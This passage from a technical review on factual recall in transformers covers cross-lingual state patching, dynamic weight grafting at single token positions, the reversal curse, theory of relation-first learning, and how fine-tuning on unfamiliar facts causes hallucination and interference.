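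Fierro and colleagues studied what information the final token's state contains before the answer appears by copying that state from an English prompt into another prompt at the same layer.

| English source | Prompt that receives the state | Output | What the state carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation, but not the answer |
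| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is") | "París" | The relation, but not the output language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is") | "Berlin", not "Berlín" | The output language, but not the answer |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation reached the final token first, and the output language followed just before the answer. In mT5, both arrived in about the same layers. An English signal for "capital" can thus retrieve the capital of a country that the prompt names in Spanish. Selection predicts this if the subject's representation is largely independent of language, but the result does not rule out a lookup at the final token.

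That independence has limits. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely give consistent answers across languages when they fail to match an entity's names in those languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that even leading models struggle to retrieve a fact in a language other than the one it was expressed in.

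The relation can also be a weak point. *Paths Not Taken* examines Llama-3.2-3B in English and five other languages. When the model answered correctly, the English answer usually rose to first place in the vocabulary projection around layer 21, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it in the last layers. In about 22 percent of the failures, the model reached the right English answer but did not convert it into the prompt's language. In the rest, the right English answer never ranked first.

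At layer 16, an English word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top token at the final position in 43 percent of English prompts and 33 percent of prompts in other languages. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the measure misses relations that the model represents in another form. When the researchers averaged final-token states from prompts with five worked examples and added this average to an early layer, the relation word appeared more often and the model reached more correct English answers. The average seems to have strengthened the model's use of a relation already in the prompt. It cannot have specified which attribute to retrieve, because the same average worked across relations and languages.

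## Swapping in fine-tuned weights at single token positions

Most of the experiments so far change a model's internal states or block its attention. Nief and colleagues change its weights instead, with a method they call dynamic weight grafting. They fine-tune a pretrained model on facts it has never seen and keep both versions. They then run a prompt through the pretrained version but switch to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. If the right answer appears, the fine-tuned weights at those tokens were enough to retrieve the fact.

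### Why swap weights

What a layer adds to the residual stream depends on the vectors it receives and on its weights. With $F$ for the whole layer (attention and MLP together) and $\theta^{\ell}$ for its weights,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + F\big(x_1^{\ell-1},\dots,x_i^{\ell-1};\ \theta^{\ell}\big)$$

Activation patching overwrites $x_i^{\ell}$, the whole left-hand side, so it replaces both the layer's own contribution and everything that earlier layers added at that position. Grafting changes only $\theta^{\ell}$, so the layer still receives the vector that earlier layers produced but applies different weights to it.

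Suppose a researcher copies the pretrained model's vector at the final token into a run of the fine-tuned model. In an early layer, the copy may erase information that later attention heads would have used to select what to fetch from the subject, while in a late layer it may erase what those heads have already fetched. The answer can disappear in both cases, so the researcher can't tell whether the overwritten layers had retrieved the fact or had just passed it along.

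Weight grafting itself is older. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), found that about 0.01 percent of a model's parameters accounted for more than 95 percent of its fine-tuned performance on a task. A graft of this kind creates one new model that uses the same weights at every token, so it shows which parameters matter but not where in the prompt they matter. Nief and colleagues let the choice of weights change from token to token:

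$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=0\\[2pt] \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=1\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a component, such as the query matrix in layer 12, and $t$ is a token position. The switch $\gamma_c(t)$ determines whether $c$ uses its pretrained or fine-tuned weights at $t$.

For the prompt "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", a graft at the final token alone works like this.

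1. The pretrained weights process "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie" one token at a time. A cache stores the keys and values that each layer computes, so later tokens can attend to them.
2. At "with", the researchers load the fine-tuned weights. These compute a new query and compare it with the stored keys, so everything that "with" reads from the name comes from the pretrained model.
3. The model predicts the next token, and the researchers check whether the first token of the co-star's name is among the five most likely.

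To test the subject instead, they use the fine-tuned weights for the "Keanu Reeves" tokens and the pretrained weights for the rest. Later tokens then attend to cached keys and values that were computed with the fine-tuned weights.

The grafted models work, even though fine-tuning might have changed the internal representations so much that one version of the model could not use the other's. However, they sometimes put most of their probability on common words such as "the". The researchers suspect that mixing states with and without the new information makes the model uncertain, so it defaults to frequent words.

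### Invented films and a lenient score

The experiments use Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion parameters), Gemma 1.1 (about 2 billion), Pythia (2.8 billion) and GPT-2 XL. Nief and colleagues built three datasets of 1,000 film records each. The first pairs real actors in invented films, the second uses invented actors and films, and the third shuffles real actors among real films. In the third, for example, Keanu Reeves and Meryl Streep might star in *The Departed*. Each record also includes details such as a city, a genre and a release year. Five article-style templates and five shorter ones, some in question-and-answer form, turn each dataset into about 10,000 training examples.

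Because the pairings are random, the pretrained model cannot have learned them, which makes it a much cleaner baseline than a model that has partly learned a fact from the web.

An answer counts as correct if its first token is among the model's top five. The researchers chose this measure because a grafted model often ranks a common word or a name from the prompt above the right answer, and because a name such as Robert can begin with several different tokens ("R", "Rob", "Robert"). A different cutoff changed the scores but not the overall pattern. However, an answer can count as correct even when the model gives it a very low probability. Five randomly sampled prompts, run on Gemma with fine-tuned weights at the final token only, show how widely that probability varies.

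| Correct name | Its probability | Its rank | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer | 70.6% | 1 | Jennifer |
| Heather | 3.5% | 2 | "Ly" (91.6%) |
| Elizabeth | 4.0% | 4 | Julie (49.5%) |
| Uta | 0.8% | 5 | John (90.1%) |
| Marcia | 1.7% | Below 10 | John (15.2%) |

Four of these five count as correct, but the model would have given the right name in only one.

### Which positions are enough

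The table gives results for prompts such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", after training on real actors in invented films. The first actor is the subject.

| Tokens with fine-tuned weights | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 1.1 | Pythia | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | Weaker than GPT-2 XL | Weaker than GPT-2 XL | Weaker than GPT-2 XL | Strongest of the four |
| Final token only | Similar to Gemma | 53% | Much weaker than Gemma | Much weaker than Gemma |
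| Subject and final token | Nearly matches full fine-tuning | Nearly matches full fine-tuning | Nearly matches full fine-tuning | Nearly matches full fine-tuning |
| All except the final token | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Much better than the others |
| All except the subject and final token | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

Gemma's 53 percent with fine-tuned weights at the final token alone is direct evidence for last-token recall. The pretrained weights that processed the name had not been trained on the pairing, so the subject's representation could carry the name but not the co-star. The model still often found the answer. This condition separates last-token recall from selection, and it is hard to create with activation patching.

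A relation prior cannot explain the result either. If the graft only raised the names of film actors in general, the same five first names would top the list for every prompt, and to reach 53 percent they would have to cover more than half of all the co-stars. That is very unlikely for actors drawn at random. The graft does seem to give some general boost, since "John" is among the ten most likely tokens for four of the five sampled prompts. But a fixed boost would not retrieve "Uta" for one actor and "Heather" for another.

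The pretrained model has other facts about real actors and might use them at the final token to look up the co-star, so the result doesn't show that a bare name is enough. But Nief and colleagues report similar results for a dataset of invented actors, about whom the pretrained model has no facts. Results were also similar when fine-tuning overwrote the casts of real films.

Grafting at the subject alone tests the opposite case. The final token then runs on the pretrained weights, which were not trained on these films, so any success must come from information the fine-tuned weights added at the actor's name. General mechanisms from pretraining can then extract that information. This subject route partly worked in some models, most clearly in GPT-2 XL.

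In the other three models, accuracy was near zero when every token except the last had fine-tuned weights, so fine-tuned weights at the final token were almost indispensable. This alone would not establish last-token recall, because the models might need those weights to read an enriched subject properly. The success of using fine-tuned weights only at the final token shows that a lookup happens there.

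GPT-2 XL did much better without fine-tuned weights at the final token. Nief and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that words between the subject and the final token can extract the co-star from the enriched subject and pass the name on. They think Pythia may have the same indirect route, although it did poorly in this test. They also suggest that GPT-2 XL's 48 layers may explain its strong subject route.

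They also propose that Gemma and Llama recall more at the final token because newer models have more expressive attention. With only four models, it's hard to separate this explanation from depth. Gemma and Llama are the shallowest of the four, with 18 and 16 layers, compared with 32 in Pythia. The models also differ in training data and several design choices.

### What the relation words contribute

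Fine-tuned weights at the subject and final token nearly restore full performance, even when the words in between, "starred in a movie", run on pretrained weights. The model therefore needs little new learning at those words to retrieve the new facts. The words can still matter, because the pretrained model already represents what starring in a film means and can pass that information to the final token without fine-tuning.

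In the reverse condition, only the words in between have fine-tuned weights. In five sampled prompts from GPT-2 XL, the most likely next token was always "her" or "his", and the correct name never had a probability above 0.3 percent. "John" and "Michael" were among the ten most likely tokens every time. The model still predicted tokens that refer to people, which is consistent with a relation prior, but it could not retrieve the specific person.

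Accuracy was high for the two positions together, but some facts needed both routes. In four sampled prompts from Llama, every token except the subject had fine-tuned weights, and the correct name was never in the top five predictions. Its probability ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 percent. The sample is small, but it shows that last-token recall can fail even in Llama, where it is comparatively strong.

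Some prompts also included the film's title, which gave the model a second name to use. Using fine-tuned weights at the title alone was not enough to restore performance. Using them at both the title and the final token worked better than using them at the final token alone, so the title can help with the lookup. Using them at both the title and the first actor had inconsistent effects across models.

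### Testing the position separately from the word

The question prompts ending in "An actor named" showed that the model retrieves the co-star at the final token even when that token is not a relation word. However, one fine-tuning template also has a question about who stars in a movie with an actor, followed by an answer beginning "An actor named", so the model had been trained to produce co-stars right after "named". The test rules out a dependence on relation words, but it does not show that the model could look up the fact at any final word. A prompt ending in a word that never preceded a co-star in training would test this.

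The question form also puts "starred in a movie" before "Keanu Reeves", so the model could in principle retrieve the co-star at the name instead of adding all its stored information about the actor. The final token's continued role is more informative because the model could have finished the retrieval earlier.

### The reversal curse

The fine-tuned model has learned who starred with whom, but also how the film sentences are built and where a co-star's name belongs, so grafting its weights into a pretrained model mixes the two kinds of learning. To separate them, Nief and colleagues needed a model that had learned the task without the fact, and they used the reversal curse to get one.

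Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions and paired them at random. In one set of training documents the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another, about different people, the description came first. Once a model had learned the sentence about Barrington, they could test the reverse direction by giving it the film's title and asking for the director.

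*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the reversal curse to the training objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They connect this to Zipf's law, under which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely, so a rare fact may never appear in both orders. They propose training on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, so that "Werner Herzog starred with Nicolas Cage" also appears as "Nicolas Cage with starred Werner Herzog". With the same amount of computation, this gave far better results on reversal tasks than standard training.

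Co-starring makes the failure especially visible because the relation is symmetric. If Herzog starred with Cage, then Cage starred with Herzog. Yet a model can learn to produce Cage from Herzog without learning to produce Herzog from Cage.

The reversal curse is consistent with both the subject route and last-token recall. Training on one order can strengthen a link from Herzog to Cage, whether the model uses that link while processing Herzog's name or only at the end of the prompt. Neither mechanism automatically creates the reverse link. The curse is still useful for building an experiment about the routes.

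### Which weights carry out last-token recall

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a task model on sentences that always put one actor first, such as "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage". They fine-tuned a relation model on the same pairs in both orders. When a prompt starts with Cage and asks for his co-star, the relation model can produce Herzog but the task model cannot, even though it was trained on this kind of sentence and on both names. The two models should therefore differ mostly in whether they learned the reverse fact.

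The researchers then ran the task model and swapped in parts of the relation model at the final token. An attention sublayer's output matrix determines how its heads write what they have read into the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, swapping only the output matrices and the MLPs worked nearly as well as swapping all the attention weights and the MLPs. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers, about the last four in these models.

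Swapping in the fine-tuned MLPs without the attention output matrices reduced top-five accuracy by 29 percent in Gemma and 41 percent in Llama, which surprised the researchers. They think the output matrices turn what attention has retrieved into a signal that triggers the right lookup in the late MLPs. This is plausible, but the swap would also work if the output matrices stored part of the association themselves. Geva and colleagues' work on pretrained facts suggests that attention weights can link a subject to an answer.

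Queries, keys and values made little difference in this comparison because both models had already learned how to use them for the task. To test whether that general learning mattered, Nief and colleagues built a hybrid, starting from the pretrained model. At the final token, in the upper half of the layers, they used the task model's attention weights but the relation model's output matrices and MLPs. They then added different parts of the task model at the subject, in all layers.

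The hybrid recovered 63 percent with the task model's attention weights at the subject. The researchers conclude that last-token recall needs attention that has learned the task at both the subject and the final token. This may be because the subject's attention weights produce the keys and values that the final token later reads. If those don't suit the final token's query, the final token may fail to pick up the name in a usable form. But task-trained attention at the subject can't be strictly required, since Gemma reached 53 percent in the earlier experiment with pretrained weights at the subject and fine-tuned weights only at the final token.

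The design also assumes that the reversal curse is a real absence of knowledge. The task model's failure to output "Herzog" shows that it cannot produce the answer, but its state at "Cage" might still contain weak information pointing to Herzog. The relation model's weights might be using that information rather than looking up the fact themselves. The graft onto the pretrained model is safer from this problem because that model was never trained on the two names paired in either order. The component experiments are best interpreted as locating the weights that complete a recall process, and the position experiments independently support the existence of that process.

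Nief and colleagues located the weights but did not interpret them, so their results do not establish the mechanism. The final-layer MLPs might match a subject-specific input to a stored co-star, or they might amplify a weak answer that the new output matrices have already written. Both would count as last-token recall, because the answer first appears at the final token, but the fact would be stored in different weights in each case.

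### How this fits with the knockout results

Geva and colleagues found that disabling attention at the final token damaged recall more than disabling MLPs there. In the grafting results, the late MLPs play a larger role. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because disabling attention removes its contribution, while grafting keeps attention running with different weights.

Knocking out attention also removes the subject's name, which any lookup at the final token needs. Grafting keeps the ordinary flow of information but changes how the model processes it. Attention can therefore be essential for delivering the name even if most of the newly learned association lies in the output matrices and MLPs. This agrees with Yan and Jia's finding that late MLPs promote specific answers after attention has delivered the subject.

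The facts also differ, since Geva and colleagues studied facts from pretraining and the film facts come from a short period of fine-tuning. A model might store or retrieve the two kinds differently, and the type of training data may affect the balance between the routes. The component results are also strongest for Gemma and Llama. Last-token recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL, the one model that both studies used, so the studies could disagree about newer models without disagreeing about GPT-2 XL.

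### Real articles and remaining limits

Repetitive synthetic sentences might encourage shortcuts that ordinary text does not. Nief and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, plus five machine-written paraphrases of each. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the subject and final token again nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere else did no better than the pretrained model. Using them at just one of the two positions recovered some performance, but less than with the synthetic data, so the researchers reported accuracy for the top 50 tokens as well as the top five.

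This is a useful check on a small sample, but it has confounds. The articles mention names in varying orders, and Gemma's training data could have included news about a film before its release. The researchers also tried gentler fine-tuning on synthetic data, with a tenth of the learning rate and 10,000 examples of other text mixed in. The individual routes in Gemma again became weaker, while the overall pattern stayed the same. Complete success from one position may therefore depend partly on heavy, repetitive training. At least one of the two positions was necessary in every setting they tested.

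The largest model Nief and colleagues tested has 2.8 billion parameters, and they give no error bars. They also tried only a small part of the combinations the method allows. In a 16-layer model with five switchable parts per layer, a seven-token prompt has 560 switches, far too many to test in every combination. Some other set of weights might retrieve the facts by a path that these experiments missed, and changes at several tokens can cancel each other out.

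Recalling each of these facts takes a single step, from one actor to another. A question about the birthplace of Keanu Reeves's co-star would need a second step, and the model might have to retrieve the co-star early enough for later layers to use the name. Recall at the last token in the final few layers would leave few layers for that second step. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024) studies two-step implications of this kind in OLMo-7B and models of similar size. Its framework predicts that fine-tuning only the early layers supports one type, called "first-hop", which suggests that where a model learns a fact affects how it can use that fact.

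Grafting is also hard to apply to facts from pretraining. It needs two versions of a model, only one of which can recall the fact, that are otherwise similar enough to exchange weights. Fine-tuning provides such a pair. For a pretraining fact, a researcher would need a checkpoint from before the model learned, for example, the connection between Beats Music and Apple, and the later training would have changed much else in the model.

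## How training and fine-tuning shift reliance between subject and relation

A model in training can learn that "owned by" should be followed by a company before it learns who owns Beats Music. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a simple model goes through a similar stage, when its answers depend only on the relation. Fine-tuning can later weaken or strengthen a model's use of the subject, though researchers disagree about how.

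### Why a model learns the relation first

In Nichani and colleagues' task, each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token at random positions among noise tokens. The prompt ends with a marker, from which the model predicts the answer. Every relation has its own set of answers, so no capital is also a president. The model is a single attention head without the softmax, and the tokens' vectors are all at right angles to one another. The score of an answer $a$ is then a sum over the tokens $z$ in the prompt:

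$$\text{logit}(a) = \sum_{z} k_z\, v_{a,z}$$

Here $k_z$ is how strongly the end marker attends to $z$, and $v_{a,z}$ is how much $z$ raises the answer when the marker attends to it.

The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. For subject and relation tokens, the two quantities change at the rates

$$\dot v_{a,z} = k_z\, G_{a,z} \qquad\qquad \dot k_z = \sum_a v_{a,z}\, G_{a,z}$$

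$$G_{a,z} = P(z)\,\big(P(a\mid z) - \hat P(a\mid z)\big)$$

$P(z)$ is the share of prompts that contain $z$, and $P(a\mid z)$ is the share of those prompts with the answer $a$. $\hat P(a\mid z)$ is the average probability that the model currently gives $a$ on those prompts. The model therefore learns faster from a token that is common and on which its predictions are far off. Each rate also depends on the size of the other quantity, so growth starts slowly and then accelerates. The model can finish learning from a token with a larger $G$ before it has made much progress on the others.

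Suppose the training data cover 200 musicians and two relations, instrument (piano, violin, guitar or drums) and native language (French, German, Italian or Spanish), with each answer equally common within its relation. At first the model gives all eight answers a probability of 1/8. The word "instrument" appears in half the prompts, and the answer is "piano" in a quarter of those, so the word's push toward "piano" is $G = \tfrac12(\tfrac14 - \tfrac18) \approx 0.063$. The name of one French-speaking pianist appears in 1 prompt in 200, and the answer is "piano" in half of those, so the name's push is $G = \tfrac1{200}(\tfrac12 - \tfrac18) \approx 0.0019$, about 33 times smaller. Once the model gives each instrument a probability of 1/4 for instrument prompts, the push from the relation word disappears, and the model can reduce its error further only by using the names.

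Nichani and colleagues studied a model trained on $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, where each relation has at most $D$ possible answers. They proved that if $S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$, there are enough kinds of noise token and the initial weights are small enough, then the model gets arbitrarily close to predicting each relation's overall distribution of answers while its weights for every subject are still near zero. At that point it relies on a relation prior alone, so if asked for the capital of France, it would give the capital of a random country. With further training, the model learns the subjects too, and its error goes to zero.

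In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started at $\log 32$, levelled off at $\log 8$ and then fell to zero. The right answer's probability rose from about 1/32 to 1/8 and then to nearly 1. The proof would require 128 subjects for this setting, so the plateau can occur well outside the proof's assumptions. A head with ordinary softmax attention and random token vectors showed a similar plateau.

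A transformer can learn to predict the right type of answer before the exact answer even when no single word names the relation. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which only the statistics of 80 filler tokens indicated the relation, and it still learned in this order.

These experiments use artificial data in which every fact is about equally common. In ordinary text, some subjects appear far more often than others, so a model may still be in the relation-only stage for an obscure player after leaving it for Michael Jordan. That would fit the shortcut predictions that Saynova and colleagues found for invented names, though nobody has traced those predictions to this stage of training.

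The theory is less useful for predicting how a model will recall a fact it has learned. The single-head model sums a boost from the name and a boost from the relation, like the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues described. Nichani and colleagues also construct a model in which attention brings the subject and relation vectors to the end marker and an MLP there looks up the answer, which is last-token recall. Both designs can store every fact with a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts, under slightly different conditions, so storage capacity gives little reason to expect one over the other. Neither design has earlier layers where enrichment could happen, so the theory does not cover the full subject route.

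### Fine-tuning on little-known facts

A model that has learned a fact can still go back to answering from the relation. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, explain how fine-tuning could cause this, using a one-layer model with softmax attention. Its prompt has two tokens, a subject $s$ and a question token $p$ that expresses the relation. With attention weights $A_s$ and $A_p$, which sum to one, the score of an answer is

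$$\text{logit}(a) = A_s\, v_{a,s} + A_p\, v_{a,p}$$

For the right answer, $v_{a,s}$ is the fact's salience, or how strongly the subject's name alone favors that answer. Ghosal and colleagues prove a lower bound on salience that rises with the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining.

Suppose a question token for occupations favours "actor" over the right answer by 2, and the names of two scientists add nothing to "actor". The right answer wins if $A_s$, the attention to the name, times the fact's salience exceeds $2A_p$, where $A_p$ is the attention to the question token. When both are 0.5, the threshold is 1, so a well-known fact with a salience of 4 (which scores 2) and a lesser-known one with a salience of 2.5 (which scores 1.25) both win. If $A_s$ falls to 0.4 and $A_p$ rises to 0.6, the threshold rises to 1.2. The well-known fact still wins with 1.6, but the relation prior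 outweighs the lesser-known one, which scores only 1.0, and the model answers "actor" even though that fact is still in its weights.

Fine-tuning can cause this loss of attention. Each training example changes the attention matrix in proportion to

$$(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\,\big(\phi(s)\phi(p)^{\top} - \phi(p)\phi(p)^{\top}\big)$$

$\phi$ is a token's vector. The term $s_{\text{rel}}$ measures how much the name favours the right answer over what the model currently predicts, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measures the same for the question token. The first product in the brackets changes attention to this one subject. The second changes how much the question token attends to itself, which affects every subject that appears with that question. For an obscure actor, the question token may be a better guide to "actor" than the name is, so $s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$ is negative and training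 lowers attention to all subjects. Training on a well-known fact can make the difference positive and raise attention to all of them.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with questions about countries, sports and occupations. They kept only questions with the most common answer in each category (USA, soccer and actor) and split these into one half with more popular subjects and one with less popular subjects. Both halves contained the same relations and answers. For example, one included a question about which country Chrysler is in, and the other included the same question about the far less popular "Robinson". They fine-tuned a model on each half and tested it on questions with other answers, so repeating an answer from training could not help.

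| Training | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.1% |
| Unpopular half | 37.4% |
| Popular half | 44.5% |

Even training on the unpopular facts nearly doubled accuracy, probably because the model learned the question format, but training on the popular facts helped more. This advantage was small for the most popular fifth of the test questions and grew as the researchers included less popular ones, as the salience account predicts. If the advantage came from matching the popularity of the training and test questions, it should have been largest on popular questions.

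The Llama-7B model trained on the popular half also attended more to the subject. This agrees with the theory, but attention weights alone don't show how much the answer depends on information from the subject's name.

On broader datasets, training on the better-known half also gave higher accuracy. On MMLU history questions, Llama-7B scored 61.4 percent after training on the half it knew best, 55.6 percent after training on the other half and 58.8 percent after training on everything. On two other datasets, training on a random half gave only slightly lower accuracy than training on the popular half, which fits the prediction that well-known facts counteract the effect of obscure ones.

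### Later tests of attention to the name

Ghosal and colleagues studied facts that the model had seen but learned poorly, while Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied entirely new facts in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about known people, unknown people or a mixture, and tested it on known people who had not appeared in the fine-tuning data.

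When all the questions about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. It fell less when some of the questions concerned known people, even if the number of unknown people stayed the same. Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts this because examples with the same question push attention in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel out. Attention to the name, measured as the model began its answer and averaged over layers 12 to 24, also fell.

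The order of the training data also mattered. Dang and colleagues trained on unknown people first and then on known people, who made up a fifth of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people and was higher than when they shuffled the same data. Attention to names also recovered. Accuracy improved even for attributes that the known examples did not cover, so the gain did not come only from repeating facts the model had been losing.

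In a more direct test, the researchers added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before fine-tuning. This reduced errors on the affected attribute and on a separate set of questions based on Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the subject names fell further than it had without the penalty, so the amount of attention cannot fully explain the errors. The penalty preserves what attention layers write as well as how much they attend to each token, and what they write may matter more.

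Dang and colleagues also found that the damage spread more through wording than through meaning. They trained the model on a reasoning task about unknown people and compared the losses on variants of that task with the loss on the original.

| Variant of the task | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
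| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

If fine-tuning changes how the tokens at the end of a prompt attend to the subject's name, accuracy should drop most on other prompts that contain those tokens. An apparent increase in reliance on the relation may therefore be specific to one phrase. For example, fine-tuning could affect prompts with "worked for" but not those with "was an employee of".

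### Interference between names

Another explanation is that new facts overwrite old ones about subjects with similar names. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment while training only some of the weights.

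| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1% | 95% | 93% |
| MLPs only | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| All | 95% | 99% | 78% |
| All, with no new facts in training | – | 100% | 96% |

This is hard to reconcile with a purely attention-based account. Under that account, training only the attention weights on unknown facts should lower attention to the subjects and so hide known facts, but the model kept nearly all of its known facts. Training only the MLPs caused the full loss. Attention patterns could still have shifted in that case, because changes in the MLPs alter the vectors that later attention layers receive. The training facts were also entirely new to the model, unlike those in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, so the mechanism they propose may still operate when a model partly knows a fact.

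To test for interference, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model to assign invented places to countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 percentage points with a million new facts about city-like names, but by no more than 4 points with identifiers at any scale. Because the relation and the kind of answer were the same in both cases, the identifiers should have caused a similar drop if new facts simply taught the model to ignore subjects and answer from "country".

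The damage also increased with the similarity between the new names and real cities inside the model before fine-tuning. For 10,000 facts, it rose from 2.1 points for the least similar names to 10.3 for the most similar, with two intermediate groups in between. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, as Nichani and colleagues do. Training on one new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

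$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors of $y$ and of the new fact's answer, and $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the new subject's internal vector and the old one's. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, while learning the same about an identifier hardly changes it.

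Part of the change appears at the subject. In layer 14, the vectors at the last token of known names drifted about twice as far from their original directions after training on city-like names as after training on identifiers. This drift could damage the attributes stored in those vectors, as the subject route would suggest, or the name that a later lookup needs. Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented both the drift and the forgetting by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during fine-tuning. In their main experiment, this reduced forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

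Interference may also explain some of Dang and colleagues' results. They drew the names of all 3,000 invented people from the same lists, which had 250 surnames, so known and unknown people often shared a surname. If similar names interfere, the model's wrong answers should often be correct for a new subject with a similar name. If the model is instead relying mainly on the relation prior, its wrong answers should cluster around common answers to the question.

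The results for attention-only training suggest that a model can learn how to respond to a question without learning new facts. In theory, it can also learn to infer an unstated relation this way. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that give two subject-answer pairs and ask for the answer to a third subject. They kept the MLP that stores the facts fixed and proved that a model can learn this task by fine-tuning part of the attention matrix on relatively few examples, provided that training also supplies the relation as an intermediate step. Similarly, Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned their small transformer on such prompts for half of the subjects, and it could then answer them for the other half. In these models, fine-tuning can change the relation signal without the model having to relearn facts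 about the subjects. Huang and colleagues designed their MLP to look up the answer from the subject and relation at the final position, so their result is not evidence that trained language models recall facts at the last token.

### Learning biographies and questions together

Training can also affect whether a model relies on the subject and relation or on other clues in the text. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to teach models facts about 10,000 invented people. Every person had a six-sentence biography, and half also had six question-answer pairs. In two-stage training, the models learned all the biographies before the question-answer pairs, while in mixed training they saw both in random order. The researchers then asked the models about the other 5,000 people, whose facts had appeared only in biographies.

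Zhang and colleagues give Llama 3.2 3B's results for each attribute in a short 2026 conference paper with the same title.

| Attribute, in the order of the biography | Two-stage | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

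Both models could complete the biographies almost perfectly, so they differed in how well they answered questions about facts they had stored. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the averages were 10.5 and 48.9 percent.

The biographies explain much of this. The name appears only in the first sentence, and the fourth might begin "He was involved in work as a". By then the model has also seen a birth date, a city and a university, which together can identify the person as well as the name does. A question such as "What is the job of Meghan Charles?" supplies only the name and the relation, so a model that learned to predict the job from the whole biography can't use most of what it learned.

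Zhang and colleagues tested this by shortening the biographies to only the name and the relation, as in "Meghan Charles was involved in work as", and training a simple classifier to predict the job from the model's final state. The classifier kept 81.6 percent of its full-text accuracy after mixed training, but only 47.8 percent after two-stage training. So mixed training makes the model rely more on the name and relation together and less on the surrounding text. The test doesn't measure whether the balance between the name and the relation changes.

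Zhang and colleagues found much worse results for inputs without the relation words, and conclude that the relation is essential for encoding the attribute. But this result is compatible with any role the relation might play. If the text stops at "Charles", the model's final state is mostly about the next word, and Charles's job could still be present in an earlier layer.

### Gradient agreement and shared parameters

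To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues measured whether biographies and questions push a model's internal state in the same direction. For each held-out person, they took the state just before the model produces an attribute, in a late layer (layer 26 of 28 in Llama), and calculated its gradient for the biography and for the question. They kept only the directions $U$ that matter for recall and calculated the cosine similarity:

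$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\langle g^{\text{qa}}U,\; g^{\text{bio}}U\rangle}{\lVert g^{\text{qa}}U\rVert\,\lVert g^{\text{bio}}U\rVert}$$

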